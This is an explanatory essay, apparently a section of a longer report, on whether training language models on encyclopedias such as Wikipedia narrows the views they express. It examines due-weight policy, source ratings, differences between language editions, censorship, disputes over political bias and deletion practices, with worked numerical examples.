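# Whether training on consolidated reference sources narrows the range of views language models represent

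## What would it mean for reference sources to narrow a model's views?

A large language model produces text by predicting how a passage is likely to continue. Developers train it on a huge collection of web pages, books, program code, scientific articles, and reference works such as encyclopedias. Encyclopedias make up a small part of that collection, but developers often train on them more than once. The writers of an encyclopedia article, unlike those of most other text in the collection, have read many accounts of a subject and reduced them to one. Whether learning from such summaries leaves a model with fewer facts and opinions to offer is an empirical question, but it has to be stated carefully before anyone can test it.

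### Training and sampling

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token in a text, a token being a word or a piece of a word. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more likely next time. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model, which only continues text. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) describes a base model that was given the prompt "List three causes of World War I." It continued the text as though it came from a homework-help website, complete with user IDs and timestamps.

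Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it to imitate example answers, and then to produce answers that people or other AI systems rate more highly. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose training data is fully public. Before post-training, the developers pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on long documents. The data pool is the set of about 9 trillion tokens that the developers collected and cleaned, and the data mix is the roughly 6 trillion on which they trained. The mix can contain the same source several times, so a source's mixture weight, its share of the training text, can exceed its share of the pool.

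When a user asks a question, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and the software draws one, then repeats the process for the next token. A setting called temperature (T) reshapes the probabilities before each draw. In effect, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the learned probabilities are unchanged. Below 1, probability shifts from unlikely tokens to likely ones, and at zero the software always picks the most likely token. In the University of New Mexico's *The temperature parameter* (2026), a model asked for an unconventional cat name gave some version of "Sir Whiskerflame" every time at a temperature of 0.2. At 1.4 it also suggested SpaghettiOs and Zorblax. The model was the same at both temperatures, so a single answer is poor evidence about the range of answers a model can give.

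### Reference sources and consolidation

A reference source is a work meant to summarise established knowledge, such as Wikipedia, Britannica or the Chinese online encyclopedia Baidu Baike. It is consolidated when its writers have merged many accounts into one agreed text. For example, an encyclopedia article based on thirty histories of a war is consolidated, but a collection of those histories is not, even if each one is respectable.

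A consolidated source can still present several sides of a dispute. Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy requires articles to represent published views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, so an article may describe a dispute at length. But the article gives only one account of the dispute, with one judgment about how much space each side deserves, and it generally leaves out views that very few people hold.

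### Four things that can be narrow

Consider a hypothetical ancient city whose inhabitants abandoned it for reasons historians dispute. A complaint that a text about the city is "too narrow" could mean several things.

Narrowing could mean a gap in the source's coverage, such as an encyclopedia that has no article on a city, or has one that skips the city's last century. Such a gap exists in the source whether or not a language model is trained on it.

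Narrowing could mean low factual diversity, where a model's answers make few distinct claims or repeat some much more often than others. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) call this kind of diversity epistemic diversity in *What and Whose Knowledge?* and measure it by breaking models' answers into single claims and grouping those with the same meaning. A model whose answers about a city cover its water supply, trade goods and population has more factual diversity than one that keeps returning to the founding date, even if nobody disputes any of these facts.

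Viewpoint diversity concerns positions on a disputed question, here the explanations for the city's end. A model can give many facts about the city but only one explanation. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes Overton pluralism, in which a single response lays out the whole spectrum of reasonable views, from distributional pluralism, in which a model's answers over many samples match the spread of opinion in some population. One can increase while the other decreases. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) reports that, on contested questions, the base version of Llama 2 mostly answered yes or no, while the post-trained version mostly presented both sides and was much more consistent across samples. Post-training therefore increased the range of views within each answer but reduced the variation between answers.

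The complaint could also be about similarity of output, either among repeated answers from one model (within-model homogeneity) or among answers from different models (cross-model homogeneity). In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 25 models each wrote 50 answers to open-ended queries. A group of the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models on average, whereas it would have come from a single model if each model's answers were distinct from the others'. This finding doesn't identify the cause, which could be shared web text or similar post-training as easily as a shared encyclopedia. Similar answers also need not involve a loss of views, since a hundred near-identical answers could each list every explanation historians have proposed.

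### The chain of four links

For reference sources to narrow what models express, four things have to be true together:

1. Omission: the source leaves out some views, or merges several into one.
2. Weight: the source counts for enough of the training text to matter.
3. Uptake: the model takes on the source's balance of views.
4. Output: the model's answers, and those of other models, become narrower than they would have been.

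Any of these can fail. There is no omission if the article on the city lists every explanation, and giving the article more weight would then help the rarer ones. Whether reference sources get more weight is uncertain. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) points out that Wikipedia supplied less than 0.1% of the tokens for one open model family. But encyclopedic text is often scarcer than web text, and *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) notes that it therefore gets repeated at a higher rate.

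Uptake is harder to observe in commercial models, so the cleanest evidence comes from small ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions all followed a single consistent rule, the models divided their probability almost evenly between right and wrong, matching the frequencies in the training data. When the wrong rule was more common, its lead in the models' rankings was larger than its lead in the data. With 60% of the examples following the wrong rule, the models ranked the wrong solution higher in 72% of pairs, and with 80% they did so in 90%. This only hints at a mechanism, because the models were tiny by current standards and learned arithmetic rules rather than competing schools of history.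 Writing style may also matter, since Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, cite earlier experiments in which models favoured formal, well-written text with few spelling errors, the kind of text found in encyclopedias.

The output link is the most demanding of the four because the phrase "than they would have been" calls for a counterfactual comparison. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that much of the similarity reported among models comes from answering the same prompt, though some remained after they accounted for this. Wright and colleagues found that models' factual diversity has risen over three years but is still lower than that of a set of Google search results, so the same models look broad or narrow depending on the comparison. Neither study isolates the effect of the encyclopedia,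 which would require comparing two models that differ only in the reference text in their training data.

### Five explanations and one summary

Some arithmetic shows how far weight and omission together could shift the balance of views in the training text. Suppose the training mix has 100 documents of equal length about the abandoned city, each giving one explanation: 40 blame drought, 30 invasion, 15 an epidemic, 10 the loss of trade and 5 a revolt. An encyclopedia summary of the same length gives half its space to drought and half to invasion, and leaves out the rest. If the developer adds n copies of the summary to the mix, drought's share of the text becomes (40 + n/2)/(100 + n) and revolt's becomes 5/(100 + n).

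| Explanation | No summary | Summary once | 10 times | 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drought | 40.0% | 40.1% | 40.9% | 43.3% |
| Invasion | 30.0% | 30.2% | 31.8% | 36.7% |
| Epidemic | 15.0% | 14.9% | 13.6% | 10.0% |
| Loss of trade | 10.0% | 9.9% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| Revolt | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 3.3% |

Adding one copy of the summary changes almost nothing, but adding fifty cuts the combined share of the three explanations it omits from 30% to 20%, and the effective number of equally common views (Hill-Shannon diversity) from 4.0 to 3.5. Invasion's share grows more than drought's because the summary gives them equal weight and the documents do not. Repetition alone can never reduce an explanation's share to zero.

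Fifty copies is also a lot. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which introduces a dataset of public-domain and openly licensed text, aimed for at most six repetitions of any source in a training run of a trillion tokens. With six, the omitted explanations would still hold 28.3%. A fiftieth copy also teaches a model less than a fiftieth new document would. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), repeating Wikipedia text twice did little harm, but heavier repetition gave clearly worse predictions than the same quantity of fresh Wikipedia text. The last column of the table may therefore overstate the effect of repetition, though it could also understate it if heavy repetition leads the model to memorise and reproduce the summary's wording.

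Some disputes in real training data make narrowing look attractive. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) estimates that in Dolma, an open training corpus, 31% of the relevant documents supported a link between vaccines and autism, and 66% supported magnet therapy for arthritis. A reference source that left those claims out would reduce the number of views in the mix, and few doctors would object. Counting views is not enough, because a system can look more plural just by generating unsupported ones, as *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

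### Absent views and rare views

Sampling more responses or using a better prompt may bring out a view that a model rarely produces, but a view that it cannot produce at all has to come from new training or from documents supplied with the question.

Suppose a model reproduces the shares in the last column exactly and its explanation is chosen in a single draw. Revolt then comes up about once in 30 answers, and a researcher who collects 20 answers has roughly an even chance of never seeing it. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces revolt to 0.3%, or one answer in 300. In a model that was never trained on the summary, the same change would reduce revolt from 5% to 0.9%. In this example, lowering the temperature reduces the minority view's share far more than adding fifty copies of the encyclopedia does, and at a temperature of zero every answer is drought with or without the summary. Real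 models spread such a choice over many tokens, so these figures are only illustrative, but anyone who looks only at finished answers could easily attribute the missing view to the wrong cause.

Pham and colleagues provide direct evidence that models retain competing claims. They continued the pretraining of four models on Wikipedia-style biographies of invented people, half of whom had two biographies that disagreed on one fact, such as a university. Examined layer by layer, a model trained on the conflicting versions moved towards a confident prediction until the last few layers, where probability shifted onto competing answers, while a model trained on only one version kept converging.

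Post-training can also change whether information inside a model reaches its answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared models' answers with what simple classifiers could recover from the models' internal states. Given true and false statements, some of them negated, the classifiers recovered the truth almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered badly, and post-training corrected their answers. On distinguishing human-written from AI-written German texts, post-training made the answers worse on average, although the classifiers still separated the texts well. These tasks test judgments about a text in the prompt, not views learned from a corpus, but the results show that failing to find information in a model's answers is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

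A view can be in the training data and still be completely absent from the model. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into web text in varying proportions. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the mix, but about 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. A smaller model still recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 20% of the mix, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and training allocates it to whatever reduces prediction error most, so a small body of facts may never be learned. The threshold depends on the size of the model, so these percentages do not carry over to commercial systems.

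### The rival hypothesis

That result also supports the opposite claim, that reference works widen the range of views models express. Web text is concentrated on popular subjects, while encyclopedias have articles on minor rivers and forgotten composers. Suppose the web has three documents about a second invented city, all blaming drought. If an encyclopedia article gives equal space to drought and invasion, and the developer includes it ten times, the same arithmetic as before raises invasion's share of the text from zero to 38%.

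If facts also have to pass a threshold before a model retains them, the model may learn about neglected subjects only when a reference source gets extra weight. Gu and colleagues found two ways to help when the source's share is small. They restated the facts more compactly, or randomly discarded part of the source so that each remaining fact came up more often. Discarding text increased the number of facts the model learned, so a broader corpus does not necessarily produce a broader model.

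One hypothesis predicts narrowing on subjects where the web offers many documents and many positions, and the other predicts widening on subjects where it offers few. Both could be true of the same model, in which case an average over all subjects might show no change.

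## What do Wikipedia and other encyclopedias leave out?

An encyclopedia has to leave most things out, so an omission is not necessarily a fault, but its cause matters for understanding what a language model will learn. Wikipedia's rules deliberately exclude some views. Others are missing because no volunteer has written about them. In some encyclopedias, the people in charge have kept certain views out.

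### How a view gets into an article

Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, each with its own community of volunteer editors. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts them, leaves editorial decisions to these communities except in rare legal or safety cases. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025), a guide written mostly by Foundation staff, divides the English edition's neutral point of view policy into tone and due weight. Tone means that editors should not state opinions as facts, or facts as opinions (as in "scientists believe that the Earth is round").

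Wikipedia's due weight policy says that the space a view receives should match its prominence in reliable sources, regardless of its popularity with the public or with editors. Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales suggested a rule of thumb in 2003 that editors should be able to find a majority view in standard reference texts and name prominent supporters of a significant minority view. Under his rule, a view held by only an extremely small minority does not belong on Wikipedia even if it is true, except perhaps in its own article.

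The abandoned city from the previous section shows how much these rules can remove. The 100 documents about it gave five explanations, from drought (40 documents) down to revolt (5). Suppose editors accept only 50 of them as reliable, of which 30 blame drought, 15 invasion, 4 an epidemic and 1 the loss of trade. A thousand-word article on the city's end would then give drought about 610 words, invasion 310 and the epidemic 80. It would leave out loss of trade as a tiny minority view, and revolt because no accepted document supports it. The effective number of equally common views falls from 4.0 to 2.4, and most of that fall comes from the choice of documents. This happens even though no editor has an opinion about the city.

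The policy also protects some views. Under it, editors should describe a controversy without resolving it, and they can use biased sources if the facts in them are accurate. A government website, for instance, is one-sided about the government's policies but is a good source for what they are. A rejected view can also have its own article. Wikipedia's article on the Earth does not mention modern belief in a flat Earth, but a separate article covers the history of the idea at length. The training data for a model trained on the whole encyclopedia therefore includes the belief, but in a different article from the ordinary facts about the planet.

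### The list of rated sources

Since 2018, English Wikipedia's editors have kept a public "perennial sources list" of sources whose reliability they have repeatedly argued about. The possible ratings are generally reliable, no consensus, generally unreliable, deprecated and blacklisted. Editors may cite a deprecated source only in narrow cases, such as for what it says about itself, and software blocks links to blacklisted ones. The British tabloid the Daily Mail became the first deprecated source after a 2017 discussion about its fact-checking. Many ratings apply only to some subjects or dates. Johnson and colleagues cite HuffPost, which editors consider reliable except on politics, and the technology site CNET, which editors consider generally reliable only before October 2020.

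The list has grown, though its size depends on how one counts. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (2023) found 356 web domains on it in September 2021, 36 of them deprecated and 18 blacklisted. *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* (2023), by Baigutanova, Saez-Trumper and colleagues, found 1,156 in May 2023. *What did Elon change?* (2025), which compares Wikipedia with the AI-written encyclopedia Grokipedia, counted 880. The ratings affect articles. Johnson and colleagues report that once editors have judged a source unreliable, the median time a citation to it survives falls to about a third of what it was.

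Even so, the list covers only a small part of what editors cite. Only 22.9% of English articles cited any source on it in 2023, according to Baigutanova and colleagues. In *What did Elon change?*, generally reliable sources received 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations, generally unreliable ones 2.9% and blacklisted ones 0.04%. The other 84% or so went to sources that are deprecated, have no agreed rating or are not on the list. For most articles, then, whoever is editing chooses the sources using their own judgment. The list probably matters more in articles about current politics, which depend heavily on the news outlets that editors argue about.

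### Who writes, and about whom

*Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon* (Baker and Al Sawadi, 2026) examines the most active editors of 80 English articles, half of them on controversial subjects, with 20 Arabic articles for comparison. In 14.2% of its 800 pairings of an article with one of its editors, the editor publicly identified as female. Among the pairings with location data, 67.9% involved an editor in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand or Japan, which together have roughly a tenth of the world's people. These figures cover only a small sample of Wikipedia's editors, one person can appear in it several times, and many editors don't state their sex.

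Biographies are also mostly about men. The broadcaster Sandi Toksvig told a literary festival in October 2026 that only 18% of Wikipedia's profiles are of women and blamed the mostly male editors, according to a newspaper column quoted in *Wiki*, a post on an Irish political blog (guestposter, 2026). Her figure is not a count, but it is close to the counts kept by Women in Red, a volunteer project that writes missing biographies. Those counts put women's share of biographies on English Wikipedia at about 15.5% in late 2014 and about 20% in 2025.

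It is harder to establish how much of that gap Wikipedia itself creates. Half of humanity is female, but Wikipedia requires independent published coverage before a person gets an article, and for most of history publishers wrote mainly about men. Johnson and colleagues separate the bias that editors inherit from their sources from the bias that they add in choosing among them. If women made up 20% of the people with enough coverage and 20% of Wikipedia's biographies, the editors would have added no bias. Language models also train on many of the books and newspapers that editors use, so removing Wikipedia from the training data would not close an inherited gap.

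A 2009 study by Hecht and Gergle, cited in *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026), showed that each language edition of Wikipedia gives disproportionate coverage to its speakers' own part of the world. Other work, cited by Baigutanova and colleagues, found that Wikipedia's references to scholarly publications favour authors at institutions in English-speaking countries. Even when an encyclopedia covers a place, it can rely mainly on the work of foreigners.

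### What the other language editions contain

Baigutanova and colleagues collected 21.8 million distinct subjects from all the language editions of Wikipedia in early 2023. English Wikipedia then had about 6.6 million articles, so at least two thirds of the subjects had no English article. That share overstates how much English Wikipedia leaves out, because software wrote many of the articles on the missing subjects, such as short entries on species and villages. It also doesn't measure how differently two editions treat a subject that both cover.

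Creanga and colleagues examined this for three disputed events in Romanian history. One was the Battle of Posada in 1330, in which a Wallachian force ambushed a Hungarian army. The researchers extracted 119 citations from the Romanian, Hungarian and English articles. They had a language model classify each citation as supporting the Romanian account (a heroic defence), supporting the Hungarian account (a treacherous trap), neutral or contested. Two human annotators checked a large part of the results and mostly agreed with the model.

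Only two of the 119 sources appeared in more than one edition. In the Romanian article 91.1% of citations supported the Romanian account and 2.2% the Hungarian one. The Hungarian article was nearly even, at 23.1% and 25.0%. In the English article 31.8% supported the Romanian account and none supported the Hungarian one. These percentages correspond to 45 Romanian, 52 Hungarian and 22 English citations, which makes it possible to work out the evidence available in different combinations of editions:

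| Editions used | Citations | Supporting the Romanian account | Supporting the Hungarian account |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 22 | 7 (32%) | 0 |
| English and Romanian | 67 | 48 (72%) | 1 (1%) |
| English and Hungarian | 74 | 19 (26%) | 13 (18%) |
| All three | 119 | 60 (50%) | 14 (12%) |

The English article alone provides a fairly neutral set of sources, but none of them supports one side's case. Adding the Romanian article makes the set larger but more lopsided. An article in another language does not always add a viewpoint, but in this case the Hungarian one does.

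The editions also differ in which facts they include. Creanga and colleagues had a model score the 2005 to 2024 versions of articles on the Soviet occupation of Bessarabia in 1940. The Romanian article consistently described Soviet deportations. The Russian article hardly mentioned them for two decades and covered them only slightly in 2024. This change suggests that a model's picture of such an event could depend on when its developers downloaded the encyclopedia. In articles on Vlad the Impaler's night attack on the Ottoman army in 1462, the Turkish edition scored 80 out of 100 for its emphasis on Vlad's cruelty, and the Romanian edition scored 60.

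The researchers chose these events because they are contentious, so the numbers can't be generalised to all of Wikipedia. They also had no comparison with uncontested subjects, where editions may share few sources simply because editors read their own language. The annotators were native speakers, who may have brought their own national views.

Wikipedia's language editions disagree about which sources are trustworthy. In May 2023 the Russian list of rated sources had 60 domains and the Chinese list had 211, and more than four fifths of the domains on each were absent from the English list. Baigutanova and colleagues found that the Russian edition often cited the news site lenta.ru, which English editors had blacklisted, and that the Chinese edition often cited huanqiu.com, a tabloid that supports the Communist Party. Translation can reduce this variety by carrying one edition's references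 into another. Of the Uzbek articles that cited at least one deprecated or blacklisted source, 73% began as translations.

### Capture and censorship

Wikipedia's language editions are run independently, which protects different national accounts but also makes it easier for a group of editors to take over a small edition. From about 2011 to 2020, a group of administrators, who are editors with the power to delete pages and block accounts, controlled the Croatian edition. They drove out editors who disagreed with them and kept articles that played down the crimes of the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War. In 2013 Croatia's education minister advised students not to use the site. In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation published an assessment by an outside expert, who concluded that the administrators had used the edition to promote a radical nationalist version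 of history.

The written rules did not prevent this. Johnson and colleagues count 126 editions with their own neutrality policy, but each community enforces its own. If a handful of people decide who may edit and which sources are reliable, they can cite due weight to justify whatever they prefer. This would be much harder on English Wikipedia, at least across a whole subject, because far more editors there would object.

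Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia that the Chinese search company Baidu launched in 2006, leaves out topics that the Chinese state censors. Users write the articles, but Baidu reviews edits before publishing them and has to comply with censorship law. The encyclopedia therefore has no account of the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989. China has blocked every edition of Wikipedia since 2019, so most people in the country can't easily compare the two. English Wikipedia's editors have deprecated Baidu Baike as a source. Researchers have compared language models trained on Baidu Baike with models trained on Wikipedia.

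English Wikipedia's due-weight policy leaves out marginal views, but editors can add them once enough reliable sources adopt them. Baidu Baike's censorship keeps out the 1989 Tiananmen killings no matter how much scholars publish about them.

### Is English Wikipedia politically slanted?

Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, compared Wikipedia with Britannica, whose editors work with experts. A working version of the study, described in beSpacific's *Do Experts or Collective Intelligence Write with More Bias?*, used 3,918 pairs of articles on the same subjects in US politics. The method scores articles by their use of phrases that members of Congress from one party use much more often than members of the other, such as "death tax", a Republican name for the estate tax. A negative score means that an article's phrasing resembles that of Democrats,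 and a positive score means that it resembles that of Republicans. Bias is the absolute value of the score.

Wikipedia's articles leaned more towards Democratic phrasing than Britannica's and were more biased overall. But they were much longer, and the difference in bias per word was slight. Since a model learns from the proportions in which words and claims occur, bias per word is probably the better guide to what an article contributes in training.

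An earlier study by Greenstein and Zhu covered about 70,000 Wikipedia articles on US politics. Kellogg Insight's *Is Wikipedia Biased?* reports that the collection drifted towards neutrality over time, mostly because newer articles were less slanted or slanted the other way. Revisions contributed only slightly. A collection can thus be balanced on average while many of its articles are not, which is worse for someone who reads one article than for a model trained on all of them. The method also misses a lot, since Johnson and colleagues note that 60% of the political articles contained none of the phrases it looks for. Greenstein thinks these articles are probably neutral, but an article can favour one side through its choice of facts without using either party's vocabulary.

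Rozado (2024), in a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, measured sentiment instead. He took 1,628 politically charged terms, mostly names of public figures, from existing lists and used software to classify the contexts in which they appeared on Wikipedia as positive, neutral or negative. Right-leaning figures tended to appear in more negative contexts than left-leaning ones, by a margin he calls mild to moderate. The pattern held for US presidents, senators, governors, Supreme Court justices and journalists, and for Western prime ministers. According to the summary on RealClearInvestigations (2024), he found no such pattern for British members of parliament or US think tanks. Bayer (2024), in *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, a review in the Wikipedia editors' newspaper, accepted that the report presented ample quantitative evidence.

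But sentiment is an ambiguous measure. If a court convicts one senator of fraud and another retires with honours, an accurate article about the first will contain more negative language. Johnson and colleagues recommend using sentiment analysis only with closely matched material, such as an article and the sources it cites. Rozado did not match his lists this way. Still, his results for British politicians count against the idea that editors treat the right more harshly everywhere.

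Yang and Colavizza analysed 29 million citations from English Wikipedia. Baigutanova and colleagues summarise the result as a moderate but systematic liberal lean in the choice of news media. Only 16.6% of the citations went to outlets with a political score, so the finding applies to news and is weak evidence about the books and journals that many articles rely on.

### Slanted compared with what?

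All these results depend on a baseline. The scores for news outlets, for example, come from the politics of each outlet's Facebook audience. A newspaper with mostly liberal readers gets a liberal score even if all its reporting is correct. The finding is therefore about slant relative to the public, and Wikipedia's policy does not require editors to match the public's politics.

Suppose voters split evenly on whether a chemical is dangerous, while 90% of the published research finds that it is safe. An article that gave 90% of its space to the case for safety would match the evidence but differ from public opinion by 40 percentage points. If the two political parties also disagreed about the chemical, a study that measured bias by the phrases each party uses would probably score the article as partisan.

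This objection has limits. Research alone can't determine how much space to give each view on whether a tax is fair or a war was justified. Where evidence should settle the question, editors judge it using sources they have chosen themselves. In Reason's *Can You Trust Wikipedia?* (2026), Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder, objects that very few left-wing outlets are on the restricted part of their source list. Reason agrees that editors have marked far more right-wing outlets as questionable. Wales replies that the right has more low-quality outlets, while Sanger thinks editors are feigning innocence about the cause.

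Wales's explanation could in principle be tested by comparing Wikipedia's list with the ratings other organisations give news outlets. Baigutanova and colleagues cite research in which such ratings largely agreed with one another. If Wikipedia's list matched them, Sanger would have to argue that the outside raters share the editors' politics, which is possible but a larger claim. Johnson and colleagues warn against relying on any single rating system, because these systems often measure bias, whereas Wikipedia's editors are supposed to judge reliability.

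### The neutrality dispute of 2025 and 2026

Sanger objects partly to the policy itself. His January 2002 draft asked editors to "fairly represent all sides of a dispute" without implying that any side was correct. He contrasts this with the present text, which requires fair representation only for significant views in reliable sources and rejects equal treatment for fringe claims. Under his version, an article on the abandoned city would have to mention the revolt. He has also proposed letting several competing articles cover the same subject, in which case Wikipedia would no longer be a consolidated source.

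Republican politicians took up similar complaints. In August 2025 Representatives James Comer and Nancy Mace asked the Wikimedia Foundation for records about organised attempts to manipulate articles, particularly on Israel. In October Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the Foundation about what he considered left-wing bias, citing, among other things, Wikipedia's ratings of news sources. Wilmot (2026), in *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?*, reports that the Trump administration has since attacked the site too, and that Wikipedia's influence on AI chatbots' answers has energised its critics.

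Some of the criticism came from Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales. In November 2025 a CNN interviewer read him the opening of the article "Gaza genocide", which stated as fact that Israel was carrying out an intentional and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people in Gaza. Wales called the article one of the worst he had seen in a long time and said it fell short of Wikipedia's standards of neutrality. He had already suggested to editors that it should report that various governments, NGOs and legal bodies had either described Israel's actions as genocide or rejected that description.

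Wales has no more authority over articles than any other editor, and many editors were angry. One told him to "show your homework and argue your position". According to Wilmot, they were angry partly because they had already spent an enormous amount of time weighing the evidence. The editors Wilmot interviewed did not think of themselves as very political, and said they were loyal to policies, facts and methods.

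Both sides could appeal to the policy. It gives views weight according to their prominence in reliable sources, which supports editors who put scholarship and human rights investigations ahead of government statements. A United Nations commission of inquiry had concluded in September 2025 that Israel was committing genocide. But under the policy, editors should also present an assertion as an opinion if reliable sources seriously contest it. Israel rejected the commission's finding, and the International Court of Justice had not ruled. How the policy applies therefore depends on whether the remaining opposition among reliable sources was a serious contest or a small minority view, and the policy sets no percentage for deciding that.

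The same dispute involved Wikipedia's list of rated sources. In June 2024, editors rated the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, as generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, while accepting it on most other subjects. The ADL's *Damage Done* argues that bias continues to shape Wikipedia and that the contributions of banned editors remain unreviewed. Both the ADL and the editors who rated it are parties to the dispute.

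In June 2026 Sanger proposed WikiProject Intellectual Diversity, a group within Wikipedia that would seek to widen the range of usable sources and make decisions more transparent. Editors banned him indefinitely within days. Bandler (2026), in *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’*, reports the reasons given by the arbitration committee member who closed the discussion. Participants generally agreed that Sanger had canvassed, meaning he had publicised the discussion to influence its outcome, and that he was not there to build the encyclopedia. Many also believed he was encouraging people to expose editors' identities. Sanger denies all of this, saying that he only kept his followers informed and that he wants certain high-ranking editors to disclose their own names.

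How the dispute over Gaza affects a language model depends partly on which sentences the model trains on. The opening that Wales criticised states one position in the encyclopedia's own voice. Sanger complains that Israel's view appears only deep in the article, so a model trained on the full text would still encounter it. Wales's wording would put both positions in the opening but leave out how much expert support each has.

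## What does deletion remove from Wikipedia?

The argument over the Gaza article was about wording, and Wikipedia will still have an article on the subject whatever the outcome. But editors can also delete an article or keep one from appearing, usually because its subject has had too little published coverage. Deletion therefore probably removes more facts about minor subjects than positions on major ones.

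### How text disappears

| Route | Who decides | Usual grounds | What happens to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedy deletion | One administrator | Vandalism, advertising, copyright infringement | It leaves public view, with its history |
| Proposed deletion | An administrator, if nobody objects within seven days | Any that seem uncontroversial | It leaves public view, with its history |
| Articles for deletion | Editors debate for about a week, then one of them closes the debate | Mostly lack of notability | It depends on the outcome |
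| Draft review | One reviewer | Lack of notability or sources | It does not become an article |
| Merging | Any editor, or a debate if others object | Duplication or overlap | Some of it moves to another article |
| Ordinary editing | Any editor | Poor sourcing, undue weight | It stays in the page's history |

Most deletions are speedy deletions, which any editor can request but only an administrator can carry out. Under Wikipedia's criteria, a page qualifies only if all of its earlier versions qualify too, so a vandal can't get a sound article deleted by filling it with nonsense. In August 2025 editors added a new ground for speedy deletion, which covers articles that consist mainly of careless AI-generated text. Proposed deletion is slower, and a single objection stops it.

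Doubtful cases go to a debate called Articles for deletion. According to Wikipedia's Articles for deletion page, editors who doubt a subject's notability should search at least Google, Google Books and Google News before nominating the article. If adequate sources exist, their absence from the article is not a reason to delete it. Anyone can join the debate, including the article's author, and the editor who closes it should weigh arguments and evidence instead of counting votes. The article may be kept, deleted, merged into another or replaced with a redirect, which sends readers to a different page.

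The outcome of a deletion debate also depends on who takes part. From 2005 to 2018, fewer than 1% of participants cast half of the votes. *Survival of the Notable* (Huq and Ciampaglia, 2024) cites earlier work showing that the mix of participants who usually vote to keep and those who usually vote to delete strongly predicted a debate's outcome.

Many new editors submit a draft for review instead of publishing an article directly. Wikipedia's *Declined AFCs* lists 183 drafts that reviewers declined on 9 July 2025, about twice the number of articles that go to deletion debate on a typical day. One day is a small sample, and authors can revise and resubmit, but draft review may well keep out more articles than the debates remove. Donna Strickland had no Wikipedia article when she shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Physics. Huq and Ciampaglia report that a draft existed, but that editors had not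 considered her notable enough to publish it. The two men who shared the prize with her had had articles since 2005.

Merging and ordinary editing need no administrator. Wikipedia's guidance on merging lets any editor combine two pages if the change seems uncontroversial, and anyone can cut a sentence or a section. Text that an editor cuts remains in the page's public history unless an administrator hides it, according to Wikipedia's guide to deletion. Courts occasionally intervene. The Signpost (2025), the editors' newspaper, reported on a court order that forced the removal of passages from one article and the hiding of its revisions from 2021 to 2025.

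### What notability means

Wikipedia considers a subject notable if reliable sources independent of it have covered it in some depth. A company's press releases don't count, and neither does a passing mention in a newspaper. Notability determines whether a subject gets its own article, so a person who isn't notable can still appear in another subject's article.

Editors have written separate guidelines for some fields that get little press. An academic needs to meet only one of eight criteria, as XOR'easter and Bayer (2023) explain in *Gender, race and notability in deletion discussions*. The criteria include a significant impact on the academic's discipline, which editors often judge from citations, and a named professorship.

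### How many articles go

The Wikipedia editor JPxG tallies deletion debates in *Oracle for Deletion*. In January 2024 editors nominated 2,125 articles, of which they deleted 54%, turned 14% into redirects, merged 5% and voted to keep 14%. Another 7% of debates ended without agreement, which leaves the article in place. From 2005 to 2020 editors nominated an average of 79 articles a day and kept 16%. In late May 2026 there were about 90 debates a day, but by then they also covered proposed merges.

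These numbers are small relative to the whole encyclopedia. By Wikipedia's count, the English edition had about 7.2 million articles in May 2026 and was adding around 500 a day. At the January 2024 pace, deletion debates remove about 37 articles a day, or 13,500 a year, which is 0.2% of the total. This excludes speedy and proposed deletions.

### Biographies of women

*Ms. Categorized* (Tripodi, 2021) covers 22,174 biographies that editors nominated for deletion between January 2017 and February 2020. In that period, 17% to 18% of English Wikipedia's biographies were about women, but biographies of women made up more than 25% of nominations each month. Editors kept about 25% of the nominated biographies of women and 17% of those of men. Tripodi counts a biography that editors nominate and then keep as "miscategorized", and concludes that editors are more likely to see women than men as unimportant.

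The comparison with all existing biographies doesn't account for the age of articles. Editors tend to nominate new articles more readily than old ones, and volunteers had been adding many new biographies of women. Suppose an encyclopedia has a million old biographies, 17% of them about women, and 100,000 new ones, 27% of them about women. If its editors ignore the subject's sex and nominate 0.1% of the old biographies and 5% of the new, women account for 18% of the biographies but 25% of the nominations (1,520 of 6,000), much as in Tripodi's data.

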